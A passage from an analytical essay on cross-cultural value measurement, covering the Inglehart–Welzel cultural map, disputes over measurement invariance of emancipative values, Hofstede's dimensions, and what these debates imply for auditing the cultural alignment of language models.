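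The evidence for this is fairly good. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel found large gaps between the values of young and old in rich societies, but not in poor societies whose economies had grown little in the previous five decades. They also followed groups of people born in the same years from survey to survey. The groups did not become more traditional or more concerned with survival as they aged, though we would expect them to if young people simply grew out of their views.

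The book extends the theory from materialism to the whole map and divides modernisation into two phases. In the first, as workers move from farms to factories, values shift from traditional to secular-rational. In the second, as workers move into services and knowledge work, values shift from survival to self-expression, partly because people feel secure and partly because their jobs require them to use their own judgement.

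Inglehart and Welzel call the larger process, which has economic, cultural and political parts, the "human development sequence". Economic growth gives people the money, education and contacts they need to act on their own choices, self-expression values make them want to do so, and democratic institutions then give them the right to. They see the widening of choice as the theme common to all three parts, and they call the development "human" because "autonomous choice is a specifically human ability".

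### Forward and backward

The sequence can run in either direction, and Inglehart and Welzel clearly prefer the one that brings "human development and increasingly humanistic societies". In the other direction, threats to survival strengthen survival values, which bring "retrogression toward authoritarian and xenophobic societies". They describe a society's values as the outcome of modernisation's driving forces and "the retarding influence of tradition". Later in the book, in a passage Lundgren quotes, they write that where self-expression values are weak, "people's minds tend to be closed".

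In the 2005 book, however, this praise applies mainly to the horizontal axis. In its account, industrialisation made authority secular without freeing people from it, and mobilised the masses for fascism and communism as well as for democracy. Only the later shift towards self-expression turns modernisation into human development. By 2006, in a presentation that Lundgren discusses, Welzel was associating low scores on both axes with "chaining" individuals to "survival communities" and high scores on both with unchaining them. The survey association follows this later version when it describes a moral progression towards the upper right-hand corner. An auditor who treats the whole diagonal as progress therefore goes further than the book that set out the theory.

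If we apply the renaming test and call the left-hand end of the horizontal axis L and the right-hand end R, the sentence "This country is nearer to L, and there is nothing worse about that" no longer sounds strained. Lundgren shows that the wording of individual survey questions could also easily favour the other side. She notes that respondents in Western democracies tend to agree with "I seek to be myself rather than to follow others", and suggests that the same attitude could be described as not caring much what other people think. That statement isn't one of the map's ten indicators, but those can be reworded in the same way. For example, someone who says you need to be very careful in dealing with people could be called prudent.

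Even with the new names, one end of the axis still looks better, partly because happiness is one of the five indicators. People at R say they are happier, and almost everyone cares about happiness. Happiness is also an odd thing to count as a value, since respondents report how they are, not what they think is important. Trust has a similar problem, because someone who lives among dishonest people and says they can't be trusted is describing those people, not expressing a value. An auditor could recalculate the axis without these two indicators and see how far a model's position moves.

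As with the Family Maturity Scale, renaming doesn't change the theory, and Maslow's hierarchy is the kind of account of human needs that Taylor thought gives a framework its slope. But Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis is in one way less insulting to people at L than the labels are. If everyone has the same needs in the same sequence, people put order and prices first because they haven't been lucky enough to take food and safety for granted, and nothing is wrong with their judgement.

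### Different values or different circumstances

Lundgren thinks many supposed differences in values are not differences in values. She imagines two people who must each spend an hour outdoors and may take either a blanket or a book. The person where it is 20 degrees below zero takes the blanket, and the person where it is 20 degrees above takes the book. Each is only choosing what suits the weather, so their choices don't show that the second person cares more about intellectual stimulation.

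Her main example is support for democracy. In the survey data, more than 60% of respondents in five Arab countries strongly agreed that democracy, whatever its problems, is better than any other form of government, a higher share than in any other region. Yet in many countries with weak or no democracy, people also approve of a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament or elections. Inglehart and the political scientist Pippa Norris concluded that "paying lip service to democracy" does not show that people support democratic norms. Inglehart and Welzel likewise use people's emancipative values to distinguish those who value democracy for its own sake from those whose support is shallow or instrumental.

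Lundgren replies that the second group may face a choice that the first has never had to consider. Where a regime's fall could mean civil war, as it did in Iraq, someone can believe in democracy and still prefer a strong leader for now. Swedes and Canadians answer the same question in countries where democracy and safety have always gone together. She points to American surveys after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which many people were willing to give up civil liberties for security. So if the test of valuing democracy for its own sake is holding on to it under threat, we don't know whether people who have never been threatened value it that way.

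The example of the blanket and the book closely resembles Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis, which also holds that people want what they lack. Lundgren and Inglehart disagree about what happens when circumstances change. Inglehart would expect people to keep the priorities they formed while growing up, whereas Lundgren thinks that a Western European who moved to an unstable country might soon come to favour strong leaders.

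Inglehart and Welzel's figures on stability do not settle this. They found that countries' scores on the two axes correlate at 0.92 and 0.95 from one wave of surveys to the next, but countries' circumstances are stable too, and poor countries mostly stay poor between waves. The gaps between generations are better evidence. Old and young people in the same rich country live under the same government and in the same economy but answer differently, so something from their past must matter. However, we learn little from this comparison about the poorer countries that Lundgren is defending, because Inglehart and Welzel found no such gaps in those whose economies had not grown.

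Her criticism of how the survey measures tolerance is harder to answer. To tolerate something is to put up with it despite disliking it. Inglehart called attitudes to homosexuality a "litmus test of tolerance" on the grounds that homosexuals are the most disliked group in most societies. But in a Swedish survey that Lundgren cites, 32% of respondents had positive attitudes to homosexuality and 28% had negative ones. A Swede who has no objection to homosexuality and calls it justifiable is not showing tolerance. It is at least as serious a problem that a devout person who thinks homosexuality is wrong but would defend gay neighbours against the police gets the lowest possible score, because the question asks whether homosexuality is justifiable.

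She also suspects that all good things go together on the map because the survey left out those that might not. She suggests it could have asked about loneliness, or about whether people step in when they see a stranger being attacked, but she has no figures to show that Western countries would do worse on these questions.

### How Inglehart and Welzel defend the standard

According to Lundgren, Inglehart and Welzel accept that their idea of human development is normative but deny that it is biased against any culture, because people everywhere are able to act on their own choices. They compare it with the United Nations' Human Development Reports, which rank countries by income, education and life expectancy, and they ask whether only Westerners would rather be rich than poor or educated than ignorant. Lundgren answers that almost everybody agrees it is bad to live on less than a dollar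 a day, but far fewer people agree that one set of values is more developed than another.

The appeal to a universal ability is not enough by itself. People everywhere are also able to obey, worship and keep promises, and nobody has proposed these as the measure of development. A better argument for choice is that people who have it can still choose a life of duty or prayer, whereas people without it can't choose a different life. I&W's standard seems defensible on that basis, and many people who hold traditional values would accept it.

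But it is a standard for how much freedom people have, and the map measures people's values. A society could leave everyone free to choose and still score low on both axes, if most of its people chose religion, worried about prices and never signed a petition. So someone who thinks that widening choice is good doesn't automatically have a reason to want a country, or a chatbot, to move to the upper right.

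Inglehart and Welzel have several replies to the charge that they describe the rest of the world as catching up with the West. They say that modernisation changes direction between its two phases, so countries do not advance along a single line. They also say that it can be reversed, as economic collapse did in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain during the Great Depression, and in most of the former Soviet states in the 1990s. In their account, religious and historical traditions persist, which is why Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox and Confucian-influenced countries still form clusters on the map after decades of growth. Finally, they deny that modernisation is Westernisation, pointing out that East Asia had the fastest economic growth in recent decades and Japan the longest life expectancy.

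These replies refute the caricature that every country is moving towards Sweden, but Inglehart and Welzel still treat one direction of change as progress. They accept that a society can move the other way and that traditions last, but they call such movement retrogression and say that tradition retards change.

### Whether these values bring democracy

Another defence of the direction appeals to its results. If self-expression values bring democracy, anyone who wants democracy has a reason to welcome them, whatever they think of signing petitions. Inglehart and Welzel argue in their 2005 book that the influence runs mainly from values to institutions.

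Dahlum and Knutsen (2015), in *Democracy by Demand*, tested the claim that self-expression values promote democracy and found no support for it. Countries where these values are more widespread are more democratic. But when they compared changes between the early 1990s and the early 2000s, countries where the values had spread were no more likely to have become democratic. South Africa, Taiwan and Slovakia moved considerably towards democracy without a change in values, while Jordan and Russia did not become democratic even though the values spread there.

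Dahlum and Knutsen then reran Inglehart and Welzel's analysis on 58 countries and at first got the same strong result. Inglehart and Welzel measure democracy by multiplying Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties by a score for control of corruption. With that measure, adding controls for religion, schooling and ethnic diversity shrank the estimated effect by 37%. With the Freedom House ratings alone, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

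The survey has covered rich democracies more often than poor dictatorships, so they also used a statistical model to estimate the missing scores (imputation). This raised the number of countries from 52 to 92, and the effect disappeared under both measures of democracy. They also found no effect when they compared each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries, such as colonial history.

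They did find signs that people learn these values by living in a democracy. In West Germany, where the Allies had imposed democracy after the war, only 19% of people in 1959–60 said that most people can be trusted. In 2013 the figure for Germany was 45%.

Imputed scores are a weak point in any such study, although the model did well when Dahlum and Knutsen tested it on scores they already knew. The effect had also already faded in the 52 countries without imputation when they used the Freedom House ratings. *Pitfalls in the Study of Democratization*, a reply in defence of the theory, raises a more basic objection by comparing democratisation to an earthquake. As emancipative values rise, people demand more freedom than the regime allows, and the tension grows slowly until the regime suddenly gives way. Regressions that test for steady, year-by-year effects would miss this.

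That is a reasonable account of 1989, but it makes the theory much harder to refute. If values have risen in a dictatorship and nothing has happened, a defender of the theory can always say that the tension is still building. Testing the theory requires identifying in advance which regimes are under strain.

### The dispute over predicted value change

In *Why the Future is Democratic* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2021), Welzel argued that accounts of democratic decline neglect culture, and that a country's cultural zone explains about 70% of the variation between autocracy and democracy. Welzel predicted that the long-term future would be much brighter than most people imagine, because development was still changing values in democracy's favour.

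*Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022), a critical response in the same journal, examines Welzel's index of emancipative values in its online appendix. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines twelve questions about choice, equality, autonomy and voice. Among countries with surveys at least 15 years apart, the index rose in those that were already democracies in 1995, but in 29 that were not, the average went from 0.35 to 0.36. Colombia gained 0.14 and Brazil 0.09, while Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan each lost 0.09.

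Welzel's charts show the values rising in such countries too. The critics attribute the difference to imputation. They say Welzel treats the whole present gap between old and young as a lasting difference between generations, projects it into the past, and adds a further increase for every year, which guarantees a rising line. The method also produces strange estimates, such as that Rwandans became more emancipative during the civil war and genocide of the 1990s, and that Saudis today are more liberal than Swedes were between the world wars.

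The critics also tested whether the index could predict changes in democracy. For 77 countries, they used each country's values to calculate how democratic it should have been in 2013, and therefore whether it should become more or less democratic. By 2020, seven of the 37 countries that should have become more democratic had done so, and nine had become less democratic. Of the 40 that should have become less democratic, 13 had, during a general decline in democracy. Predicted and actual changes were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). The counts are not entirely reliable, since the appendix lists Japan, Pakistan and the Philippines in both groups. Seven years is also a short time to test a theory about generations, although the critics note that Welzel had credited the index with anticipating the recent democratic decline in Poland and Hungary.

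Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answered in *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic* that people with emancipative values are more likely to resist autocrats and populists who try to limit their freedoms. They also reported that worldwide support for democracy had stayed high and roughly flat, while younger generations held more emancipative values than older ones.

Both sides' figures could be correct. If the young are more emancipative and stay that way, national averages should rise as the old die, unless something makes people of all ages less emancipative. Inglehart and Welzel's theory allows for that, since insecurity can reverse the trend. But then the forecast depends on whether people will feel secure, which can't be predicted from surveys of their values. The critics' finding that emancipative values rose mainly in existing democracies also fits Dahlum and Knutsen's view that people learn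 these values from living in a democracy.

### How language models represent changing countries

Language models learn from text, and a good deal of what people write about social change describes societies becoming steadily more secular and liberal. A model that relied too heavily on this account might place countries as more secular and liberal than they are, and show the change continuing where it had stopped or reversed.

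Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) compared four models with survey results from 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. For each of the map's questions, they asked the models to estimate how a country's adults would answer, sometimes naming a year. They weighted the components of each axis equally, so their distances are on a different scale from those of Tao and colleagues. On this scale, the average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map.

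When the prompts named only the country, the models placed it on average between 0.15 and 0.24 from its position in the latest survey. The placements were often out of date. The survey wave that best matched a model's placement of a country was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini and 7 years older for Claude. Adding the latest survey year to the prompt made almost no difference.

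The table gives each model's average error along the two axes, the share of real change it reproduced in the ten countries that had moved in a fairly straight line, and its success with six countries that had changed direction. Positive errors are towards self-expression or secular-rational values.

| Model | Self-expression error | Secular-rational error | Share of change reproduced | Reversals reproduced |
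|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.000 | −0.047 | 0.56 | 1 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.043 | −0.049 | 0.45 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.085 | −0.046 | 0.58 | 2 of 6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.118 | +0.067 | 0.68 | 0 of 6 |

The errors only partly fit modernisation theory. Three of the four models place countries too far towards self-expression, as the theory predicts, but three of the four also place them too far towards tradition. Only Qwen errs towards the upper right of the map. All four understate how far the ten countries moved, whereas a model biased towards progress should overstate it.

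The reversals fit this explanation better. India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe all changed direction sharply on the map during the period. A model counted as reproducing a reversal if its path for the country turned at least 120 degrees at the right time and covered at least half the real distance. The models did this in four of 24 cases. GPT-5.5's path for South Korea turned by only 2 degrees, while the real path turned by 129. However, the models also moved countries too little when there was no reversal, so part of this failure may come from a general tendency to underestimate movement.

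Daryani and colleagues also tested whether the models' movements matched the timing of real change. Nearly every country in the sample drifted towards the secular and self-expression poles, so a model could look accurate by applying the same drift everywhere. The team therefore shuffled the order of each model's movements and checked whether they then matched the real ones less well. They did for Gemini and just about did for Claude. Shuffling made no clear difference for GPT-5.5 and Qwen across the 36 countries that had moved appreciably, although GPT-5.5's movements did match the real timing to some extent in the 14 countries with four surveys.

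Qwen comes closest to a model that has learned the general story but little of each country's history. It leans towards both of the favoured poles, doesn't capture the timing of changes and never changes direction sharply. Even so, it reproduces only about two thirds of the change in the countries that moved steadily. In four countries that had hardly changed, all the models showed more movement than the surveys did. Daryani and colleagues measured the size of this movement but not its direction, so it could equally be noise or a false picture of progress.

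## Whether value scores can be compared across countries

When Daryani and colleagues reported that a model had misplaced a country, they took the country's position in the survey as correct. Auditors do the same when they measure how far a chatbot's position is from Finland's or Jordan's. A country's position comes from averaging people's answers, and we can compare two countries' averages only if people in both use the questionnaire in the same way. This problem extends beyond the cultural map. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European attitudes to family and gender, points out that Hofstede, Inglehart and Schwartz all infer a culture's values by averaging individuals' answers.

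### How equal views can produce unequal scores

Survey researchers call the property they need measurement invariance. They usually define it with a factor model, which treats an answer as the product of an underlying trait, such as support for sexual freedom, and a few other influences:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the answer we would expect from someone whose trait is zero. The loading is how much the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one. The error is whatever else affected that person's answer, and it averages out over a large sample.

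Suppose a survey asks people in three countries how justifiable divorce is, on a scale from 1 to 10. The columns on the right give each country's average answer if its average trait is 5 and if it is 8.

| Country | Intercept | Loading | Average answer, trait 5 | Average answer, trait 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| B | 2 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

When the trait is 5 in all three countries, people have the same views, but their scores range from 3.5 to 6.0. Perhaps the translators in B chose a milder word than "justifiable", which would raise every answer there by about a point. In C, views on divorce depend less on the trait, so the gap between A and C widens as the trait rises.

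Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, gives an example that involves no translation error. People in two countries are equally favourable to something, and on a four-point scale both averages should be 3.5. If people in one country prefer extreme answers and people in the other avoid them, the averages move towards 4 and 3. This difference, up to a third of the scale's range, has nothing to do with values. Sokolov adds that real differences in answering style between countries are often small.

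Invariance comes in degrees. A scale has configural invariance if the same questions reflect the same trait in every country, even if the strength of that relationship varies. It has metric invariance if the loadings are also equal, as in A and B, and scalar invariance if the intercepts are equal too. Metric invariance is enough to compare how much the trait rises with income in two countries, but comparing their averages requires scalar invariance. A distance on the cultural map compares averages, so it requires scalar invariance.

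### Testing the map's scales

To test a scale, researchers fit the factor model to several countries at once, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ between countries. They then force the loadings to be equal, and after that the intercepts too, checking how much worse the model fits each time. A common measure of fit is the CFI, which is close to 1 for a good model, and a drop of more than 0.01 is a warning sign. The method needs several questions about the same trait because it looks for questions that are out of line with the rest. If people in one country add a point to every answer, no question stands out, and researchers may mistake the habit for a stronger trait.

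Few people had tested whether World Values Survey scores can be compared across countries before José Alemán and Dwayne Woods published *Value Orientations from the World Values Survey* in 2016. Using all the data from 1981 to 2014, they tested both axes of the map and Welzel's later revisions of them, the indices of secular values and emancipative values. According to Sokolov, they concluded that the scores were mostly not comparable, except among a few rich Western societies. They thought Welzel's revision might be an improvement, but the new indices didn't behave statistically as he had proposed. But their test of emancipative values covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by one country each, and left out one of the index's twelve questions.

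Sokolov tested that index in all ten zones. The index's questions fall into four groups of three. The table also shows how strongly each group's national averages correlated with an index of effective democracy.

| Component | What the questions are about | Correlation with democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable | 0.81 |
| Equality | Whether men should come first in education, jobs and politics | 0.73 |
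| Voice | Priority for free speech and for more say in government, at work and locally | 0.58 |
| Autonomy | Whether children should learn independence and imagination, and not obedience | 0.57 |

The full index failed even the configural test. In every zone, at least one question had a loading that was negative, statistically insignificant or below 0.3, the usual minimum. One of the worst was the question about protecting free speech, which Sokolov had to drop in five zones before the model would run and which had a loading below 0.3 in two others. The rich Western zones, where Alemán and Woods had found the scores most comparable, also differed from one another.

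Some of this may be due to the method. People answer the questions about voice and autonomy by ranking or selecting from a list, and ordinary factor analysis doesn't suit such answers. But the equality questions don't have this problem, and they also failed.

Choice did better but still clearly failed the strict test across the ten zones, where its CFI fell from 1.000 to 0.911 with equal loadings and to 0.557 with equal intercepts. Sokolov then used a more tolerant Bayesian method, which allows the loadings and intercepts to differ slightly and checks whether the data are compatible with that. For the zones, Sokolov assumed that about 95% of the differences would be within 0.2 of zero, and choice passed. For individual countries, Sokolov widened the margin to about 0.44, and choice passed in four of the survey's six waves, failed in one and had a mixed result in the other.

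The countries that fitted worst in those two waves were all Muslim-majority, including Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Morocco. In most of them, views on homosexuality were less closely related to views on abortion and divorce than elsewhere. Sokolov suggests that this is because Islamic law allows abortion and divorce in some circumstances but treats homosexual acts as crimes. He still thinks these countries' averages are meaningful. People there who privately accept homosexuality may tell an interviewer that it is never justifiable, but he thinks this hardly distorts the average because acceptance really is low. This reasoning is a little circular, because if people hide their views, the figure showing low acceptance may be wrong.

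The result for choice doesn't show that scores on the map can be compared across countries. Two of the three choice questions are among the map's ten indicators, but the abortion question belongs to the vertical axis and the homosexuality question to the horizontal one, so neither axis consists of questions that passed together.

### The arithmetic of closed scales

Welzel objects on statistical grounds that a country can fail these tests just because its average is near the end of a scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, nobody can answer 0, however strongly they disapprove. Welzel explains in *Measurement Equivalence?*, a summary of a talk, that answers have less room to vary together as a country's average approaches either end, so the questions appear less closely related, regardless of how people understand them.

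Yes-or-no questions make this easier to see. Suppose that in a permissive country 45% of people accept abortion and 55% accept divorce, and that everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. The correlation between the two answers is 0.82, the highest those percentages allow. In a strict country, 2% accept abortion and 12% accept divorce, and again everyone who accepts abortion accepts divorce. The gap is still ten points and people's views are related in the same way, but the highest possible correlation is now only 0.39. Real averages can be this close to the end of the scale. Armenia's average of 1.1 for whether homosexuality is justifiable means that at least roughly nine in ten Armenians must have answered 1.

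Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) conclude from this, in *Non-invariance?*, that a failed test doesn't show that people in different cultures understand the questions differently, because the same arithmetic applies in every culture.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that statisticians have factor models for answers in ordered categories. These models assume that a graded attitude lies behind each answer and estimate how the attitudes are related, so they can detect a relation even when most answers are at the bottom of the scale. Sokolov tested the full index with such a model, and the index still failed. But his Bayesian test of the choice component, the part of the index that did best, treated the ten-point answers as normally distributed, although in most countries they were bunched at 1 or had several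 peaks. Welzel's objection therefore applies more strongly to this component, and it may explain some of the poor fit in countries where hardly anyone accepts homosexuality.

### Judging an index by what it predicts

*Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (Welzel and Inglehart, 2015) proposes that researchers judge an index mainly by how it relates to other variables, not by how closely the answers to its questions correlate. Welzel and Inglehart argue that a set of values can lack any coherence within individuals and still matter a great deal when countries are compared. Support for choice and support for voice, for example, correlate at only 0.22 among individuals but at 0.62 among countries. They attribute the difference to random errors in individual answers, which cancel out in a national average. They report that their measures explain 60% to 80% of the differences between about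 100 countries in development, cultural heritage and the performance of institutions.

In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel replies to a critic and calls the principle behind this "compositional substitutability". Two countries can reach the same total with different mixtures of answers. On his view, the mixtures are interchangeable if the same totals are associated with the same outcomes, and equivalence requires nothing more.

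But averaging removes only random errors. A bad translation shifts everyone's answers in a country in the same direction, and the shift remains in the average. If it affects two questions alike, it also creates a correlation between them across countries. Sokolov simulated 100,000 people in 100 groups, with two attitudes that correlated at about 0.25. When he gave each group its own bias, similar for both attitudes, the correlation between group averages rose to 0.55. This increase is not far from the one that Welzel and Inglehart attribute to errors cancelling out.

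This shows that bias could produce such a jump, but not that it did. Sokolov put people into groups at random, so the groups barely differed until he added the bias, whereas real countries differ a great deal. His corrections to real data had smaller effects. Adjusting the choice scores for measurement error weakened their correlation with people's willingness to fight for their country from −0.50 to −0.44, and their correlation with democracy from 0.81 to 0.70.

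Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, make the same criticism using two simulations, data on the choice questions, and earlier research on intelligence and answering styles. They agree with Welzel that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions. But they show that a systematic bias can affect exactly the correlations a theory predicts, so finding those correlations doesn't rule the bias out. Meuleman and colleagues add that checking an index against outcomes in many countries already assumes its scores are comparable.

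Welzel can answer that this begs the question, since he defines comparable scores as scores that correlate with the same outcomes. But this definition is too broad. The number of dentists per head probably correlates with development and good government too, and it isn't a measure of values. A national total is also not enough for Welzel's own theory, which depends on individuals demanding democracy. Teorell and Hadenius had already objected, in *Democracy without Democratic Values*, that if emancipative values don't form a coherent set within individuals, it is hard to see how they could lead people to act together.

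A total score that predicts well can also obscure which of its parts matter. In Sokolov's data for 60 countries, the full index accounted for 69% of the variation in democracy, and choice and equality alone accounted for 66%. Voice made no clear difference once he controlled for either of them. This is odd for a theory of democratisation, because voice is the part that measures whether people want more say in government.

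In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) say they have shown, with a mathematical proof and data, that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance, and that this non-invariance doesn't affect how well emancipative values explain and predict other things. They therefore reject the "unquestioned authority" of the tests. They seem right about that, because a test can fail for several reasons, and only some of them make the scores misleading. But an inconclusive test doesn't show that the scores are comparable. The case for comparing them then depends on their links to outcomes, which Fischer and colleagues have shown to be open to the same doubt.

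### Detecting a trait or defining a standard

Much of this dispute is about whether the index is a reflective or a formative measure. A reflective measure is supposed to detect a trait that people already have and that causes their answers. If the trait is real, the answers should rise and fall together, and any good selection of questions should detect it. A formative measure adds up parts that a researcher has chosen to count, and those parts don't have to be correlated. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, would not be defective if income, education and life expectancy were unrelated in some country.

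Welzel and Inglehart say that their value measures are formative, so tests designed for reflective measures don't apply. Sokolov doubts that they treat the measures as formative. If the next survey left out all the questions on one component, he argues, researchers would probably estimate emancipative values from the other three and expect much the same results. That makes sense only if the index is reflective, with all four components as signs of one underlying thing. Welzel had also used factor analysis to support the index. And even a formative index can suffer from translation errors, so calling it formative doesn't make its scores comparable.

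The sociologist Maksim Rudnev had objected to the formative approach on other grounds. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev points out that a score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because someone who gives the most liberal answers on choice and equality and the least liberal on voice and autonomy gets the same score as someone who gives the opposite answers. Rudnev also calls the approach "authoritarian in nature" because the researcher decides that the concept exists and, if the answers in Uganda don't fit together, concludes that Ugandans haven't developed it enough. Welzel and Inglehart describe the scores as a "performance", which Rudnev says makes nations seem to be taking an exam in emancipative values.

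Welzel found this objection absurd. He replied that if it were a good one, science would have to ban all normative theory, and medicine could no longer define health.

The comparison with health is fair. Doctors do decide what counts as health, and their definition is useful partly because it lets them say that someone who feels fine is ill. But doctors have to argue for what they include, and don't claim to have discovered it by factor analysis. People can argue back, as many deaf people do when doctors class deafness as a disorder. If emancipative values resemble health in this respect, Welzel has to defend his choice of questions too. Parents who want obedient children can read the twelve questions, see that wanting obedience lowers their score, and ask why. Nobody can justify this just by pointing to the data, because on Welzel's account he didn't derive the questions from the data.

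That is why the value judgement is easier to see in the formative defence than in the reflective one. On the formative view, "Emancipative values rose in Colombia" is clearly what Alexandrova calls a mixed claim, because the definition of emancipative values includes a judgement about freedom. Sokolov calls this "essentially normative measurement", since a score records how far a society's answers are from a liberal and egalitarian ideal. Welzel and Inglehart come close to agreeing in a passage Sokolov quotes. They write that a score shows how much appeal emancipatory ideals have in a society, and that whether most of its members wish to be measured by those ideals "is a different question." This weakens the comparison with medicine, because people who go to a doctor usually want to be healthy.

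### What an audit borrows

Very little of this dispute has reached the people who audit AI systems. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) describes the World Values Survey as a "nonbiased tool" whose consistent metrics "ensure comparability", and points to its random sampling and careful translation. But random sampling doesn't control how people use the scale, and careful translation makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) uses the map's ten questions and calls its axes a "parsimonious yet robust taxonomy".

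Some auditors mention the problem. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) uses the survey as its "ground truth" and cites Alemán and Woods on the difficulty of comparing answers between countries. It scores each question separately, as the share of people who answer on the affirmative side, which avoids Rudnev's ambiguous totals. But invariance can't be tested with a single question, so the comparison has to assume it. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* says explicitly that Alemán and Woods's finding has implications for judging alignment, and uses the European Social Survey, whose values questionnaire has done better in invariance tests.

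For an auditor who thinks of the map as reflective, biased answers matter more in practice when the gap between scores is small. On the question about homosexuality, Sweden and Armenia are more than seven points apart, too far for translation or answering style to account for the difference. But GPT-4o's distances from Finland and Andorra differ by only 0.01, so a slight bias in either country's answers could change which country is closer to GPT-4o.

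Even an auditor who accepts Welzel's defence can't apply all of it to a chatbot. The defence combines a definition of emancipation with evidence that national scores correlate with national outcomes. A chatbot has no economy, elections or public institutions, so that evidence can't show that its score means what a country's score means. This leaves only the definition, which auditors who cite the map as an established method seldom state. Their readers see that a model is a distance of 4.10 from Jordan on what looks like a neutral instrument, but don't learn that the instrument's creators defend it as a standard they chose.

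Auditors could use only the three questions about choice, which are the most likely to be comparable across countries. Sokolov recommends something similar to political scientists, and suggests that old norms about reproduction are more alike across cultures than "Western-centric ideas of political liberty and permissive parenting styles". But he also recommends choice as the main indicator of differences in "modernization and moral evolution". His tests support using the questions to compare how far people in Sweden and Peru accept divorce, abortion and homosexuality, but an auditor who thinks greater acceptance is more evolved would have to argue for that separately.

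## Hofstede's dimensions and the nation as the unit of values

Even if two national averages are comparable, someone has to decide that nations are the groups worth averaging. In a recollection published by the IACCP (2019), an association of cross-cultural psychologists, Geert Hofstede describes struggling with the IBM questionnaires until he began to analyse countries' average answers instead of individuals' answers. This moved his interest "unintentionally" from personal values to national cultures. The averages fell into four patterns, which became the first four of his six dimensions.

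### From IBM staff to country scores

Some of the dimensions' names are misleading without their definitions. Uncertainty avoidance is how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. In an individualist society, people look after themselves and their immediate families, while in a collectivist one, close-knit groups protect their members in exchange for unquestioning loyalty. A masculine society expects men to be tough and women to be tender, while a feminine one expects men and women alike to be modest and to care about the quality of life.

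Hofstede turned the IBM questions into a standard questionnaire, the Values Survey Module, so that other researchers could repeat the comparison. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) begins by asking people to imagine an ideal job and to rate how important various features would be, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). One feature is a boss they can respect. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, give the general formula for a country's score on a dimension, which uses four questions:

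D = λ₁(Q₁ − Q₂) + λ₂(Q₃ − Q₄) + C

Each Q is the country's average answer to one question. Hofstede supplied the weights λ₁ and λ₂, and the constant C moves the scores into a convenient range. Suppose the weights are 35 and 25, the constant is 20, and the four averages are 2.6, 2.0, 3.1 and 2.7. The score is then 35 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.4 + 20 = 51. If the first average were 3.0 instead of 2.6, the score would be 65.

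Because the constant is chosen for convenience, only the differences between countries' scores are informative. Hofstede insisted in 2013 that even these are valid only for matched samples, meaning people who are alike in every measurable way except nationality. His 1980 book, *Culture's Consequences*, compared employees in seven occupational categories across 40 of IBM's national subsidiaries. These employees didn't have to resemble their compatriots, because if IBM staff everywhere were ten points more individualist than their neighbours, the differences between countries would stay the same.

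Hofstede's example of getting this wrong was a study by Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa, who gave the questionnaire to 329 Arab students in Sharjah and were surprised that the students' scores differed from his for the Arabic-speaking region. His scores for that region came from only 141 IBM employees in seven countries, around 1970. Hofstede replied that the two groups were not comparable, and that researchers who survey a new population should expect to reproduce the differences between his country scores but not the scores themselves. This is awkward for anyone who measures how far a chatbot's score is from one of his published scores, since a chatbot matches IBM's staff of 1970 even less well than the students did.

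### Ailon turns the dimensions on the book

In *Mirror, mirror on the wall* (2008), the organisation scholar Galit Ailon analysed *Culture's Consequences* in terms of its own dimensions, as if the book were itself a culture. She argued that this "mirroring" reveals a normative viewpoint and a political subtext that devalues some cultures and overvalues others. She also suggested that by dramatising tensions within "the Euro-American elite", Hofstede obscures the more serious inequality between that elite and everyone else (quoted in Magala, 2013).

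We can try her method on Hofstede's 2013 article, beginning with power distance. He defines it in terms of accepting unequal power, which doesn't make either end better. But he adds that societies with large power distance tend to be unable to resolve power struggles peacefully, and that compromise becomes more likely as the distance shrinks. The research itself looks high in power distance. IBM's employees answered questions that others had chosen, and Hofstede decided what their answers meant and named the results. The employees had no chance to object to being called collectivist or masculine. Almost every survey works this way, so this hardly discredits Hofstede in particular, but a researcher who admires small power distance has some reason to be uncomfortable with it.

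Hofstede's preference for individualism shows mostly in what he explains. He writes that individualism tends to increase with modernity, and that old tribal links make "the survival of collectivism understandable" in the United Arab Emirates, but he doesn't suggest that the survival of individualism needs explaining anywhere. Similarly, with the Family Maturity Scale, only the low scorers needed explaining. Moulettes and Fougère (2007), in *Development and Modernity in Hofstede's Culture's Consequences*, find this pattern throughout the book's second edition, which they read as dividing the world into a "developed and modern" side, mostly "Anglo-Germanic" countries, and a "traditional and backward" one.

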